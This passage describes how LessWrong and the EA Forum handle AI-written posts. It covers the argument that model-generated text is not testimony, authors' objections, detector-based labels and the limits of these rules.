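The revision draws on the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), which starts from the idea that when people share words, readers mainly want contact with the thinking behind them. The essay claims that, as of 2025, text from a language model has no such thinking behind it, so it can't do what a person's words do and people shouldn't share it as if someone had written it.

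LessWrong's announcement argues that the rule makes sense even if language models do think, because the thoughts behind the text would still not be the author's. A reader might ask why the author is so confident about a claim, only to learn that the author didn't write it and isn't confident. This is a serious problem for forecasts, because an AI researcher's statement that "I'd be surprised if this took until 2030" is useful evidence only if the researcher really would be surprised.

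The argument is weaker for claims that readers can check. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a table of test scores is just as informative if a model wrote the paragraph around it. Articles about AI timelines usually contain both checkable facts and personal judgments, so the rule matters more for the judgments.

Some authors objected that they use models only to express their own thoughts. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, often dictates a rough draft, has Gemini turn it into prose that resembles Nanda's earlier writing, and then edits it. Read strictly, the rules would have required blocks for several of Nanda's most popular posts, and readers might take the blocks as a sign to skip those posts. Nanda suggested that authors could instead declare that they stand by a post as much as if they had written it themselves.

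A moderator replied that people, including many experienced users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study accepted most AI paragraphs unchanged, including ones that made them seem more extreme than they wanted, which gives the moderator's claim some support. Another moderator worried less about false statements of opinion than about the implied promise that every sentence is worth reading.

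The moderators agreed that Nanda's posts were fine, partly because the posts scored zero on the detector. But the detector assesses wording, and the testimony argument is about whose thoughts the words express. The detector could pass a model's ideas that an author had reworded, and flag an author's own ideas if a model had written them up.

The EA Forum (2026) first asked authors to disclose machine-written text. Some disclosed when they didn't need to, while others posted low-effort machine text with a note claiming they had edited it substantially. In July 2026 the forum switched to automatic labels based on the detector Pangram. Posts get no label or one of three, from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written". Authors can check the label while drafting and dispute it afterwards.

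The moderators decided against a ban because some writers find language models very helpful for expressing their ideas. They also decided against leaving everything to readers' votes, because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained few or no ideas, and readers had to spend time finding that out.

One commenter objected that the policy may label text whose claims a person has carefully checked, if a model wrote the sentences, but doesn't require a label when someone repeats a model's faulty reasoning in their own words. Another replied that readers can judge an argument for themselves, but they can't tell whose words they are reading and have a right to know.

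Neither forum reports any test of whether its rules make readers' beliefs more accurate. The label experiments suggest that readers won't discount a labelled argument much, so the rules may do more good by discouraging careless posts and saving people time. The rules are also likely to miss small edits that matter, such as a change from "might" to "is likely to". Both forums would count this as light editing, but readers no longer get the author's real opinion. To prevent that, authors have to check that each hedge in the final version still matches what they believe.
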